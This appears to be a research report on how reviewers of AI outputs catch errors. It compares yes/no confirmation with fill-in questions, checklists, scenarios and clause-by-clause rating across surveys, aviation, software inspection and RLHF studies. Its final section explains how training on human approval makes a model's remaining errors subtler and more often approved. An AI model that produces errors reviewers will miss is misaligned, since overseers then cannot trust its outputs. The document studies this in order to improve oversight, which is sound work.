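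People with more complex benefit histories were more likely to accept the statement. Each additional period on benefits around the time of the earlier interview raised the chance of accepting it by about 18 percentage points. Of those whose payments had stopped one to three months before that interview, 80% accepted it, compared with 48% of those whose payments had stopped at least 14 months before. In one analysis, more agreeable people were also more likely to accept it, but that link was no longer significant after controlling for other personality traits.

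Eggs and Jäckle conclude that most of these people had trouble remembering. If so, the satisficing measures failed to predict the error because lack of effort wasn't the main problem, and people who tried to answer properly could still find the statement believable. In the model of checking, the problem would then be a low *d* (the chance that a check finds the error) more than a low *c* (the chance that anyone checks). But the evidence can't rule out that some people were saving effort, because the measures describe someone's habits over a whole interview and 280 households is a small sample for detecting modest effects.

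As with the small errors in Yeary's letters, the false statements that were nearly true passed most often. The wrong-year figure in the Jelmoli summary is this kind of error.

Reminding people of their earlier answers did better in a larger experiment. In *Is that still the same?*, Jäckle and Eckman (2016) randomly assigned 1,325 people in a German telephone survey to different versions of the same questions. Some heard their answer from the year before and then a question such as "Is that still the case?", while others answered without a reminder. Reported changes in jobs and benefits matched official records for 85% of the items that could be checked, with no significant difference between the versions. When something was true of a person in both years, such as receiving a benefit, those who heard their old answer and then "Is that still the case?" or "Has that changed?" were right more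 often than those who had no reminder. When it was true in neither year, all versions did about equally well. The researchers found no sign that people said "yes" just to finish the interview faster.

The two studies are compatible. In the experiment, the reminders repeated what people had actually said, and most of it was still true, so on average the reminders helped about as much as they hurt. But a reviewer's job is to catch the first answers that are wrong. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, showing reviewers its answer could make them more accurate overall but let more of its mistakes through.

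The people who answered from scratch also had only their memories to rely on, and that seems to matter more than whether someone confirms or supplies a fact. Yeary describes a 1963 experiment in which Maynes asked credit union members to state their savings balance. Of those he asked to consult their records, 85% came within 1% of the true balance, compared with 49% of those he asked not to. Both groups answered a fill-in question, so a designer who wants the benefit of that format also has to make sure that the reviewer opens the source.

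### Typing the data twice

Researchers who type paper questionnaires into a computer can check the result by *visual checking*, which means comparing the screen with the paper. This is like a long series of item checks. In *double entry*, someone types everything a second time, and a program lists each place where the two versions differ. The second typing is like answering a fill-in question for every value on the sheet.

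In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 sheets of data using double entry, visual checking or a single round of typing with no check. Visual checking left 2,958% more errors than double entry, or roughly 31 errors for every one, though this ratio doesn't show how common errors were with either method. Students who checked visually did not do significantly better than those who typed the data once without checking.

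Two-thirds of the students who checked visually left errors that gave them a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of how consistently a set of test questions measures the same thing. The value was sometimes off by more than 0.4 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. One mistyped number can do this if it is far enough from the others.

These students were checking their own typing, and people may be especially poor at seeing their own mistakes. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*. They entered 20 sheets themselves, planted errors in them, and asked 412 students to find and correct the errors with one of four methods. Double entry was again much more accurate than visual checking, and it was also more accurate than reading the data aloud, alone or with a partner.

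Double entry takes longer, so part of its advantage might come from the extra time people spend with the data. The evidence is indirect. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015) notes that earlier studies consistently found double entry the most accurate method but disagreed about its speed. Some even found it faster than the alternatives, which would be odd if time explained the whole advantage. But Barchard and colleagues found that reading aloud alone was faster than double entry and less accurate, as one would expect if time mattered. A better test would have visual checkers spend as long on each sheet as people who retype it.

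When double entry turns up a mismatch, somebody has to decide which version is right, and people can make the two entries agree with each other instead of with the paper record. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve mismatches. AI review could have the same problem. A reviewer who types 533 and is then told that the AI found 869 may accept the AI's number without looking at the table again.

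### Why supplying a fact works

A person who confirms a figure has to find the right figure and compare it with the one shown. The comparison is easy to do badly, because someone who expects the figures to match may overlook a difference. A person who supplies a figure only has to find it, and a program or an auditor does the comparison.

Hospitals make a similar distinction when a second nurse checks a medicine. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse gives the answer first, the second nurse is confirming it, even if the hospital's form calls both procedures a double check.

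The benefit depends on the two people, or the person and the machine, making different mistakes. Suppose an AI system has given a wrong figure. Let *b* be the chance that the reviewer who looks up the figure also gets it wrong, and let *s* be the chance that a wrong answer from the reviewer is the same as the AI's. Then for a fill-in question

P(error passes) = *b* × *s*

If reviewers misread one figure in 20 and a tenth of their mistakes match the AI's, only 1 in 200 of the AI's errors will go unnoticed. Typing data twice works so well because random typing errors rarely coincide, as these invented numbers illustrate.

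Errors in AI outputs are often less random. In the Jelmoli table from the first section, the easiest wrong figure to pick for 2020 is the one in the next column, so a reviewer who picks a wrong figure will probably make the same mistake as the AI, and *s* may be close to 1. The false approval rate would then be about 5% instead of 0.5%, which is still low. Asking for the figure helps less when it depends on a definition that the reviewer doesn't understand, as with the errors that participants in the Beck experiment mostly missed. Many reviewers would probably give the same wrong answer because they share the same misunderstanding. If reviewers copy the AI's figure, both *b* and *s* are 1 and the question catches no errors.

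### What it costs

Yeary's results allow a rough estimate of how much extra work blank forms create. Suppose an auditor writes to 1,000 customers like those of the store, and 50 of the accounts are wrong. With positive forms, customers confirm about 15 of the wrong balances, and the auditor has to follow up about 211 accounts because customers object or don't reply. With blank forms, the auditor catches all 50 errors, as long as the customers' own records are right, but has to follow up about 484 accounts, most of which turn out to be correct. Blank forms therefore require about 18 extra follow-ups for each extra error caught.

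The number of extra investigations needed to catch each additional error falls quickly as errors become more common. If 100 of the 1,000 accounts are wrong, the blank forms still need only about 275 extra investigations, but they catch about 31 more errors, or one for every nine extra investigations. This supports Yeary's advice to keep blank forms for accounts that an auditor has reason to doubt. With the higher rate of wrong balances that Warren found at the credit union, each additional error caught would take more investigations.

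An employed reviewer can't throw the question away, so fill-in questions will have different drawbacks. Reviewers will need time to open the source and find each fact, and somebody will spend time on mismatches that turn out to be the reviewer's own slips. Reviewers under pressure can also answer only the easy parts, as many of Sauls's borrowers did with their five-part form. An empty field is still more useful to the organisation than a "yes" given without checking, because it shows which fact nobody has looked up.

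## Do checklists help people find errors?

A reviewer who has several facts to check usually works from a list, and hospitals, airlines and software companies have used checklists for decades. People use some checklists to remember steps, such as giving a patient antibiotics before an operation, and others to search for errors in finished work, as a reviewer of AI outputs does. A checklist can be very good at preventing forgotten steps without helping anyone notice a wrong figure.

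### Reminders in the operating theatre

The best-known checklist study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), tested a 19-item checklist that reminds surgical teams to do things such as confirm the patient's identity and the operation before the first incision. Eight hospitals introduced it, in cities including Toronto, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients before the checklist to 0.8% afterwards, and complications in hospital fell from 11% to 7%.

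Urbach and colleagues found a much weaker result in 2014 at 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had required hospitals to report on their use of surgical checklists. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% in the three months before a hospital adopted its checklist and 0.65% in the three months after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Complications hardly changed. Critics replied that many teams had probably filled in the checklist without following it, and that three months was too short to judge its effect.

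Both studies compared hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist, without randomisation, so other changes at the same time could have produced an improvement or hidden one. The critics' reply is the most useful part of the dispute for people who design reviews of AI outputs, because it implies that a completed checklist is poor evidence that anyone carried out the checks.

### Answering without looking

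Airlines use checklists both to guide work and to check it. Degani and Wiener (1991), who studied cockpit checklists for NASA, describe a *do-list*, which pilots follow item by item as they set up the aircraft, and a *challenge-response* list, which they run through after setting it up from memory. With a challenge-response list, one pilot reads out an item, both look at it, and the other pilot calls out its state. The list is therefore a series of small reviews, although the pilots are checking their own work.

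In 1988 the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 tried to take off without extending the flaps, which give a wing more lift at low speed. They had given the proper responses to the checklist. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a safety brief for aircraft operators, quotes the investigators' finding that less than a second passed between challenge and response. It also quotes a NASA report on pilots who gave the right answer as soon as they heard the challenge, without looking at the item, especially in busy phases such as the approach to landing.

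Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, found the same habit on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights and noted every deviation from the airline's procedures, however small. He recorded 194 deviations in how crews used checklists. In 43 of these, a pilot answered without looking at the item, answered before looking, or said the item was correctly set when it wasn't. One captain answered "On" about an air supply that was off, and may have looked at the switch without taking in its position.

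Such lapses are rare compared with the number of checklist items. One airline's ten checklists had 197 items, and Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at well under 1% per opportunity. But most switches are usually in the right position, so a pilot who answers without looking is usually right, as were Yeary's customers when they signed a correct balance without reading it. A better measure is how often crews notice that something is wrong. Berman's notes give a rough estimate of this. Crews caught 32 of the 62 mistakes they made in configuring the aircraft, through a checklist or otherwise. They knew he was watching, so other crews may do worse.

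Rank seems to have affected who spoke up. Monitoring captains caught 28% of the flying pilot's deviations, compared with 12% for monitoring first officers. Captains usually have more experience, which may explain part of the gap, but a first officer may also hesitate to correct a captain. A junior employee reviewing an output that a manager wants to use is in a similar position.

Airlines try to prevent empty answers by requiring pilots to state the condition of each item. When one pilot reads out "landing gear", the other has to reply "down, three green", meaning the three green lights that show the wheels have locked. Other items require a number, and Berman counted it as a deviation when a pilot said only "set". These items are fill-in questions, and the pilot has to read the instrument to answer them honestly.

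"Down, three green" is the right answer on every normal landing, so a pilot can learn to say it by reflex. A number that changes from flight to flight is harder to recite by reflex. Reviewers of AI outputs could develop the same habit. If the answer to "Which year does the source give?" has been 2020 for fifty documents in a row, a reviewer may well type 2020 for the next one without opening it. A fill-in question protects against unchecked answers only if the reviewer can't predict the answer.

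Long lists make careless answers more likely. Degani and Wiener describe an airline whose checklist for a short-haul jet had 81 items between starting the engines and take-off. Short-haul pilots may run through their checklists up to ten times a day, and pilots at this airline worried that their colleagues were not doing it properly. Among airlines that flew the Boeing 757, one required 50 checks before take-off and another only 13. Supporters of short lists argued that the aircraft's computers already monitored many of the items, while opponents pointed out that computers fail.

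According to Degani and Wiener, legal departments would always include a doubtful item on a checklist. Organisations that review AI outputs are likely to feel the same pressure to add questions, because after an error it is easy to ask why a question was missing and hard to show that including it would have made reviewers less careful about the others. The cockpit evidence can't show how long a list should be, because it comes from observation and interviews, not from experiments that assigned crews to different lists.

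### Specific questions in software inspection

Studies of software inspection provide better evidence, because researchers could assign methods at random and count the errors people found. In an inspection, several people separately check a document for errors, then usually meet to combine their findings. In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili published an experiment with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta then repeated it with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies and reported the results in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

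Teams of three inspected two requirements documents, which set out what a program has to do. A 24-page document described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, and a 31-page document described a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in one document and 26 in the other, all naturally occurring. Each reviewer searched alone for up to two hours and then met with the rest of the team.

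The experiment compared three ways of searching:

- **Unguided reading.** Reviewers received only a list of fault types, such as missing functions and inconsistent information.
- **A general checklist.** Everyone in the team used the same questions, taken from several industrial checklists. They included "Are the goals of the system defined?" and "Are the requirements clear and unambiguous?"
- **Scenarios.** Each reviewer looked for one class of faults by following a procedure. One scenario told the reviewer to find every data object in the document's overview, write down its type, units, acceptable values and initial value, and then answer questions about whether the document used it consistently. Another told the reviewer to look for a sequence of events that would leave the system stuck in one mode.

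The table averages the detection rates that Porter and Votta list for each team's inspections.

| Method | Students (16 teams) | Professionals (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided reading | 37% | 25% |
| General checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenarios | 51% | 38% |

The general checklist did not beat unguided reading. Among the students, the small difference could easily be due to chance. The professionals did significantly worse with the checklist than without it, but with only four inspections in each condition, this is weak evidence that checklists do harm. The evidence for scenarios is more convincing because their advantage was statistically significant in both groups. Even so, professionals using scenarios missed most of the known faults.

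The scenarios did better than the checklist despite covering less. After the experiment, Porter, Votta and Basili applied the scenarios and estimated that they addressed about half of the faults that the checklist covered. They also found that students with scenarios were no worse than the others at finding faults outside their scenario, though one would expect reviewers with such narrow tasks to miss more of them.

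It is hard to tell which feature of the scenarios helped. They had more specific questions than the checklist, but they also included steps to follow and things to write down, and each team member had a different task. Having to list the data objects probably makes reviewers more likely to check at all, because they can't do it without reading the document. A narrow task may make each check more likely to find an error, because the reviewer knows what to look for.

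Teams were also not assigned to methods entirely at random. Those that used scenarios on the first document had to use them again on the second, because their members could not forget what they had learned. So there is some risk that the scenario teams happened to be more able. None of the experiment's four measures counted false alarms, so the results don't show whether scenarios led reviewers to report more faults that weren't there.

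Meetings did not make up for weak individual reading. Among the professionals, teams found about 5% of the faults for the first time in the meeting, but left out about 7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that the other members may have talked the reviewer out of reporting a fault, or that the reviewer may have forgotten it.

Later inspection experiments have given mixed results. In some, step-by-step reading again found more faults than a checklist, but others found no advantage.

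### Vague items as small endorsement prompts

The general checklist may have failed partly because of its wording. Someone who reads "Are the requirements clear and unambiguous?" has to decide which requirements to examine, what could make one ambiguous and how much ambiguity is acceptable. A reviewer faces the same decisions when asked "Is this summary correct?" A vague checklist item is therefore a request to endorse part of the output.

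Suppose an AI system writes a function that reads a customer's discount from a file. If the file is missing, the function returns a discount of zero, but the company wants the program to stop and report the problem. A reviewer given the checklist item "Is error handling adequate?" can reasonably say yes after finding some lines that deal with errors. If the item is instead "What does the function return when the file is missing?", the reviewer has to trace the code and write "zero".

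The reviewer may still see nothing wrong with zero. A program can compare the two Jelmoli figures, but only someone who knows what the company wants can tell that zero is an error.

In *Active Design Reviews*, Parnas and Weiss (1985) describe a review method they built around questions of this kind. They were helping to redevelop the flight software of the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft, and thought that reviewers of its design could too easily say nothing. So the designers wrote questionnaires that reviewers could complete only by using the design documents. One question was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" Parnas and Weiss rejected asking whether such an assumption exists, because that makes it "too easy to say 'yes'".

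Designers read each completed questionnaire and met the reviewer, who might have to defend the answers. Reviewers also received different questions, so that, for example, a specialist in a device checked the assumptions about that device while a programmer looked for inconsistencies. The questionnaire still had a lapse. Another question on the same page asked whether the assumptions described a function's effects on other functions, which a reviewer could answer with a bare "yes".

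*Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs* (Clements, 2000) later listed conventional review questions alongside instructions that require a written answer. In the table, an "exception" is an error condition that a program can signal.

| Conventional question | Instruction in an active review |
|---|---|
| Are exceptions defined for every program? | Write down the exceptions that can occur in each program |
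| Are the programs sufficient? | Write a short program that uses the design to carry out a given task |
| Is the performance of each program adequately specified? | Write down each program's maximum running time and the shared resources it may use |

The task in the second row is the most demanding. A reviewer who tries to use the design will discover what is missing, even if nobody thought to ask about it. But this takes much longer than answering a question, and doing it for every AI output would soon take more time than the outputs save.

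Clements argues that bored reviewers tend to give the answer designers want, and that yes/no questions let them do so. This is the same concern as acquiescence, and it applies to precise yes/no questions as well as vague ones. Vagueness and the yes/no format are separate weaknesses, and the inspection experiments changed both at once.

The evidence for active reviews is much weaker than the evidence for scenarios. Parnas and Weiss report finding many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they had no comparison group and were judging their own method. Scenarios grew out of their proposal, so the experiments on scenarios are the closest thing to a test of active reviews.

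Someone also has to write the specific questions. An organisation can reuse "Is error handling adequate?" for every piece of code it reviews, but the question about the missing file suits only functions that read files. Porter and Votta expected that each workplace would have to develop its own scenarios. In an active design review, the designers write the questions, which works because they know what their design assumes. If an AI system wrote the questions about its own code, it would probably leave out the cases it had overlooked when writing it. To guard against gaps in their questionnaires, Parnas and Weiss also asked a few people to review the design as a whole.

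### Checklists for code review

Most programmers today review small changes to a program on a screen instead of inspecting a long document with a team. A later randomised experiment tested checklists in this setting. The researchers hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and assigned them to three groups. One group had no help, another had an 18-item checklist beside the code, and the third had a guided version of the same checklist, which showed only the items relevant to one piece of code at a time and highlighted that piece. Everyone reviewed one small change with three defects and two larger changes with nine and ten defects.

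Reviewers in all three groups found few defects, averaging 12.5% of those in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% of those in the larger ones. There were hints that the guided checklist helped with the small change, but they disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. In one large change, the guided checklist seemed to do slightly worse than no help. There were also hints that the ordinary checklist helped with the hardest change. With so few defects found and so many comparisons, these results are not strong evidence for or against checklists.

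About 72% of the developers did not regularly review code, and many did not understand the code they were reading. On the two large changes, they correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about what the code did. A checklist can direct reviewers to the right lines, but to find errors they also have to understand what those lines do.

Both lists in this experiment consisted of item checks. Reviewers marked each item to show that they had considered it or had found a defect, but did not have to write down what they had learned about the code. Even in the guided version, which required them to mark the current items before continuing, they could click through without checking anything. The experiment therefore tested whether directing reviewers' attention and forcing a response helps, but not whether asking them what a function returns would help. Developers who used the guided version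 also took about half an hour longer on average.

The researchers suspected that the guided version controlled the order of work too tightly for large changes. Skilled reviewers may find a fixed order especially unhelpful. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes how reviewers whom others had recommended as excellent worked on real changes, based on observing them and interviewing them afterwards. They followed whatever seemed likely to help them understand the change. None of them had to use a checklist, so this doesn't show that one would have made them worse. But the findings suggest letting reviewers read in any order, as long as they answer the questions before they approve the code.

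## Do people rate AI text better when the judgement is split into questions?

Companies that develop language models have people rate outputs to learn which model gives better answers. They also use the ratings in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which they train a second model to predict what people will approve of, then train the language model to score well on those predictions.

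In both cases the rater usually gives an overall rating, such as a mark from 1 to 5 or a choice between two answers. A developer can instead ask about each sentence, each kind of error or each item in a rubric. Several studies have collected both kinds of judgement on the same outputs, so they provide more direct evidence on this report's question than surveys, audits and inspections do.

Most of them measure agreement between raters, though, because nobody has an answer key. Agreement is informative, since two raters who disagree about whether a sentence is true can't both be right, but raters can also agree on a wrong answer. If three people approve the Jelmoli summary without opening the table, they agree perfectly even though none of them has checked the figure of 869 tonnes.

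### Judging summaries clause by clause

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, compared the two ways of rating on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The summaries ran to about 200 words and the sources to several thousand. Three people rated how faithful each summary was to its source as a whole, on a scale of 1 to 100 for the stories and 1 to 5 for the articles. Another three went through it clause by clause and marked whether the source supported each one. The score was then

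faithfulness = supported clauses ÷ all clauses

Scores for the same summary varied much less when people judged clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. For another set of article summaries, written by models that could not copy long phrases from the source, it fell from 11.7 to 9.3. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

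Part of this improvement may arise simply because the score adds up many small judgements, so random mistakes partly cancel out. Raters can then agree on the total while disagreeing about the parts. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, the source supports 90% of them, and each rater misjudges one clause in five at random. The standard deviation of their scores would be √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 25), or 8 points, which is close to the spread in the study, but their average score would be 74 instead of 90.

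In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), raters of students' written answers agreed better on the overall score than on individual criteria. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine.

The raters in the summary study did better than my invented ones, who made random mistakes on one clause in five. All three real raters gave the same verdict on 82% of the clauses about stories and 74% of those about articles, compared with about 52% for the invented raters. But different people used the two methods, and the overall ratings for the stories came from an earlier project, so some of the gap between the methods may come from differences in the raters and the scales.

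Krishna and colleagues also measured accuracy by changing a name or inserting a negation in 50 clauses and mixing these with 50 unchanged ones. Raters judged 92% to 93% of the clauses correctly. But nobody gave the same errors to people who rated whole summaries, so the result doesn't show whether splitting the judgement helped.

The choice of rater mattered even when everyone answered the same narrow question. In a screening test with similar errors, workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 62% of the clauses correctly, when guessing would have given about 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience judged about 90% correctly.

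Raters took a median of 41 seconds to judge a clause, but nearly two minutes for each of the first five clauses of a summary, while they were still getting to know the source. At 41 seconds each, 25 clauses take about 17 minutes. To save time, Krishna and colleagues tried scoring summaries on a random half of their clauses. These scores ranked the summaries in much the same order as scores based on all the clauses (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), though the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%.

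Sampling makes sense for comparing models but not for approving a particular output. A reviewer who reads half of the clauses will, on average, see only half of the errors. Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling may fail to identify problems in summaries with very few errors. They thought this mattered little in 2023, because the summaries they studied had many errors, but it matters more with today's better models.

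### Judging medical answers sentence by sentence

For a more recent study, *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to 100 questions that patients had sent to an online health service. Doctors wrote a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 wrote the rest. Three physicians judged each answer twice, once as a whole and once by rating up to six of its sentences separately. Each time, they said how far they agreed that the text was correct, was relevant and communicated risks.

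The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa. If raters choose between *k* options,

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

The agreement score equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by picking options at random. The ranges in the table cover two ways of processing the sentence ratings.

| Property | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement when rating sentences |
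|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that sentence ratings suit properties that a rater can judge from a single piece of text. Relevance is harder to rate this way because it depends on the rest of the answer. A missing warning is even harder to rate because there is no sentence to mark as wrong.

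The high agreement on correctness is weak evidence that the physicians caught errors, because they found almost everything correct. Average scores were 0.98 out of 1 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for the doctors. If two physicians had each marked a random 97% of the sentences as correct without reading them, they would have agreed about 94% of the time, and with three options kappa would have been about 0.91. The real physicians presumably did read the sentences, but their agreement could be high even if they missed most of the few errors there were. Bologna and colleagues did not plant errors to test whether the physicians would catch them.

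The clearest sign that splitting helped comes from the doctors' answers. Physicians gave them only 0.78 for correctness when judging whole answers, but 0.99 when judging sentence by sentence. The doctors' answers were shorter than the models', and the researchers suspect that physicians judging a whole answer mistook length for quality. The higher score is more believable because a team of doctors had curated these answers as references. If that score is right, rating sentences separately mainly kept physicians from marking down correct answers. It may also have hidden some real faults, since every sentence can be correct while the answer leaves out something important or gives a dose in one sentence that doesn't fit the next.

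Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for rating it as a whole. The physicians found sentence ratings harder and were no more confident in them, though they reported less frustration. The researchers calculated that judging three sentences would take about as long as judging the whole answer and give similar scores. This again helps more with comparing models than with catching individual errors.

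### Lists of criteria

A rubric or checklist divides the judgement by requirement instead of by sentence. For example, if a user asks for a vegetarian recipe that takes less than 30 minutes, the checklist might include the questions "Does the recipe contain meat?" and "How long does it take?" In 2024, Cook and colleagues tested a method called TICK, in which a language model writes yes/no questions for each instruction. They asked people to score AI answers with or without the checklist. Agreement between scorers was 0.194 without it and 0.256 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

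That is an improvement, but raters with a checklist still disagreed a great deal. Raters who share a list also check the same requirements, so they can agree more even if the list omits a requirement that the answer breaks.

In a larger and more recent comparison, lawyers did worse with a rubric than when comparing two documents. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. Practising lawyers then scored the documents against a detailed rubric or chose the better of two. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

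| Measure | Rubric | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Share of single comparisons in the intended order | 54% | 67% |

Preferences also took less than half the time. The two measures differ so much because the first combines many judgements. There were about 51 preferences for each task, so if each has a two-in-three chance of being right, the lawyers as a group will usually get the order right. Rubric scores were barely better than chance in single comparisons, so averaging them helped little.

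These results don't show that preferences catch more errors. The researchers varied quality by changing the model's instructions, and the better documents may contain just as many wrong facts as the worse ones. The rubrics gave points for specific elements of substance, style and structure, and deducted points for faults such as invented material. If the three versions differed mainly in ways the rubric did not cover, even perfectly accurate rubric scores would not reveal the intended order. Long documents can also look better than short ones in a direct comparison, even if they are no more accurate.

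Overall preferences are not very consistent either. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four preferences for each of 1,752 pairs of AI answers, with each judgement taking about three minutes. On average, a rater's choice matched the majority of the other three 67% of the time. This agreement was 74% for questions about a table of numbers, 72% when the instruction included the text that contained the answer, and 60% for open questions such as whether tomatoes contain MSG. Such open questions often have a factual answer too, but the rater has to look it up.

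Some properties seem to suit a yes/no question better than a comparison. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes pilot studies on whether a reply made sense in a conversation. Raters struggled to say which of two sensible replies was more sensible, so the researchers asked only whether each reply was reasonable. The same probably applies to facts in a summary. A rater can check whether the source table gives 869 tonnes for 2020, but asking which of two wrong figures is better is likely to produce inconsistent answers.

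### Why raters overlook factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what overall ratings miss. One group of online workers rated 900 outputs from 1 to 5, using their own criteria. Another group checked the same outputs for ten types of error, such as repetition, irrelevant material or factual mistakes, by answering a yes/no question about each. The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request had much less effect.

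The researchers conclude that overall ratings give factual errors too little weight. But their estimate depends on the second group having found the errors, and a further experiment suggests that this group missed most of them. If many outputs labelled accurate contain factual errors, the difference in marks between outputs labelled accurate and inaccurate will be too small. The first group may also have cared about factual errors but not noticed them.

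In a further experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and had online workers check the answers for errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
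| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every flagged answer was wrong, the workers found only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and a tenth of those in authoritative ones. They also got the order of the tones backwards, flagging the cautious answers most often. According to the researchers, those answers contained the fewest factual errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' sample contained only about 60 answers for each tone, so their rates are rough, but the gap is too large to be explained by the small sample.

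The workers who missed these errors had answered a specific question, "Is the response factually incorrect?", and had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The question specified a type of error but not a fact to check, so it had the same weakness as the vague items in software checklists.

Acquiescence can't explain the missed errors, because "yes" meant that the answer was wrong. Raters seem more likely to have trusted confident text or avoided the effort of searching. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for errors, twice the rate for overall marks, but they earned the same whether they spent ten minutes on Wikipedia or said "no" without searching.

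A general impression can also influence the answers to specific questions, which researchers call a *halo effect*. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these down for relevance, but they also marked them down for factual accuracy, which doesn't depend on the request.

Answering specific questions can also influence the overall rating. Raters who first checked for specific errors gave overall ratings that were more closely related to those errors than the ratings of people who gave only an overall rating. A developer who wants overall ratings to reflect factual accuracy might therefore ask about the facts first.

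### Training on specific answers

An overall preference, like a thumbs down, is a poor training signal because it doesn't identify what was wrong. If one sentence in a ten-sentence answer contains a false date, a rater's preference for another answer doesn't show which sentence was responsible, or whether the problem was the date or the tone. The model has to learn that from thousands of comparisons.

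Glaese and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make the judgement narrower when they trained Sparrow, a chatbot they described in 2022. They wrote 23 rules, such as one against pretending to have a human identity. Participants tried to get the chatbot to break one named rule and then said whether it had. The researchers trained a model on these answers to predict rule violations, and used its predictions alongside ordinary preferences to train Sparrow. After training, participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, about a third of the rate for the original chatbot.

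Sparrow learned from preferences as well as rules, so the experiment can't show how much the specific questions contributed. The 8% violation rate also depends on the same kind of judgement that the researchers used in training. If participants tended to overlook certain violations, Sparrow would not have learned to avoid them, and the rate would not include them either.

In a more direct comparison in 2023, Wu and colleagues had people mark irrelevant phrases, sentences with false or unsupported claims, and missing information in long answers to questions. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error, and a false sentence lowered the reward at the point where it occurred. A language model trained this way made fewer errors than one trained on overall preferences. This is good evidence that specific answers make a better training signal, but weaker evidence that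 they help raters notice more errors, since raters who noticed the same errors as before could still provide better training data by marking where those errors were.

More recent work often trains models on rubrics. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which this worked better than training on preferences or overall scores for instruction following, medicine and science. People usually have a smaller role in this kind of training. They may write the rubric, or a reference answer that a model uses to generate one, but a model then applies the rubric to the outputs. The human contribution still matters. In *RubricBench* (2026), two human raters choosing the better of two answers were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by a model.

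### Why training on approval makes errors harder to find

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested how training a model on human approval (RLHF) affects the people who review its work. Reviewers had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether an answer to a question about a long text, or a computer program, was correct. RLHF made them more likely to accept the model's answers without making the model better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and by 18 points for the programs.

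The time limit probably made these increases larger than they would be with unhurried reviewers, but many real reviewers are in a hurry too. The study matters here because the errors changed while the reviewers were no less careful than before.

Training on approval can produce such a change in three steps:

1. The model produces a variety of answers. Some are right, some are obviously wrong, and some are wrong in ways that a reviewer is likely to miss.
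2. Reviewers reject most of the obvious errors but approve many of the subtle ones. The training signal treats a wrong answer that a reviewer approved in the same way as a right one.
3. Training makes the approved kinds of answer more common. Obvious errors become rare, so a larger share of the remaining errors are subtle.

If each round of training simply makes answers more common in proportion to how often reviewers approve them, then after *n* rounds

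share of each kind ∝ share at the start × (approval rate)ⁿ

Suppose reviewers approve 95% of right answers, 20% of obviously wrong ones and 80% of subtly wrong ones. These rates and the starting shares in the table are invented.

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| Obviously wrong answers | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Subtly wrong answers | 20% | 21% | 19% |
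| False approval rate | 50% | 68% | 76% |

In this example, training on approval is still worthwhile, because the model gives more right answers and reviewers approve fewer wrong ones in total. But a reviewer who encounters an error is much more likely to approve it than before. An organisation that measured its reviewers' false approval rate on an older model would therefore overestimate how well they check the new one.

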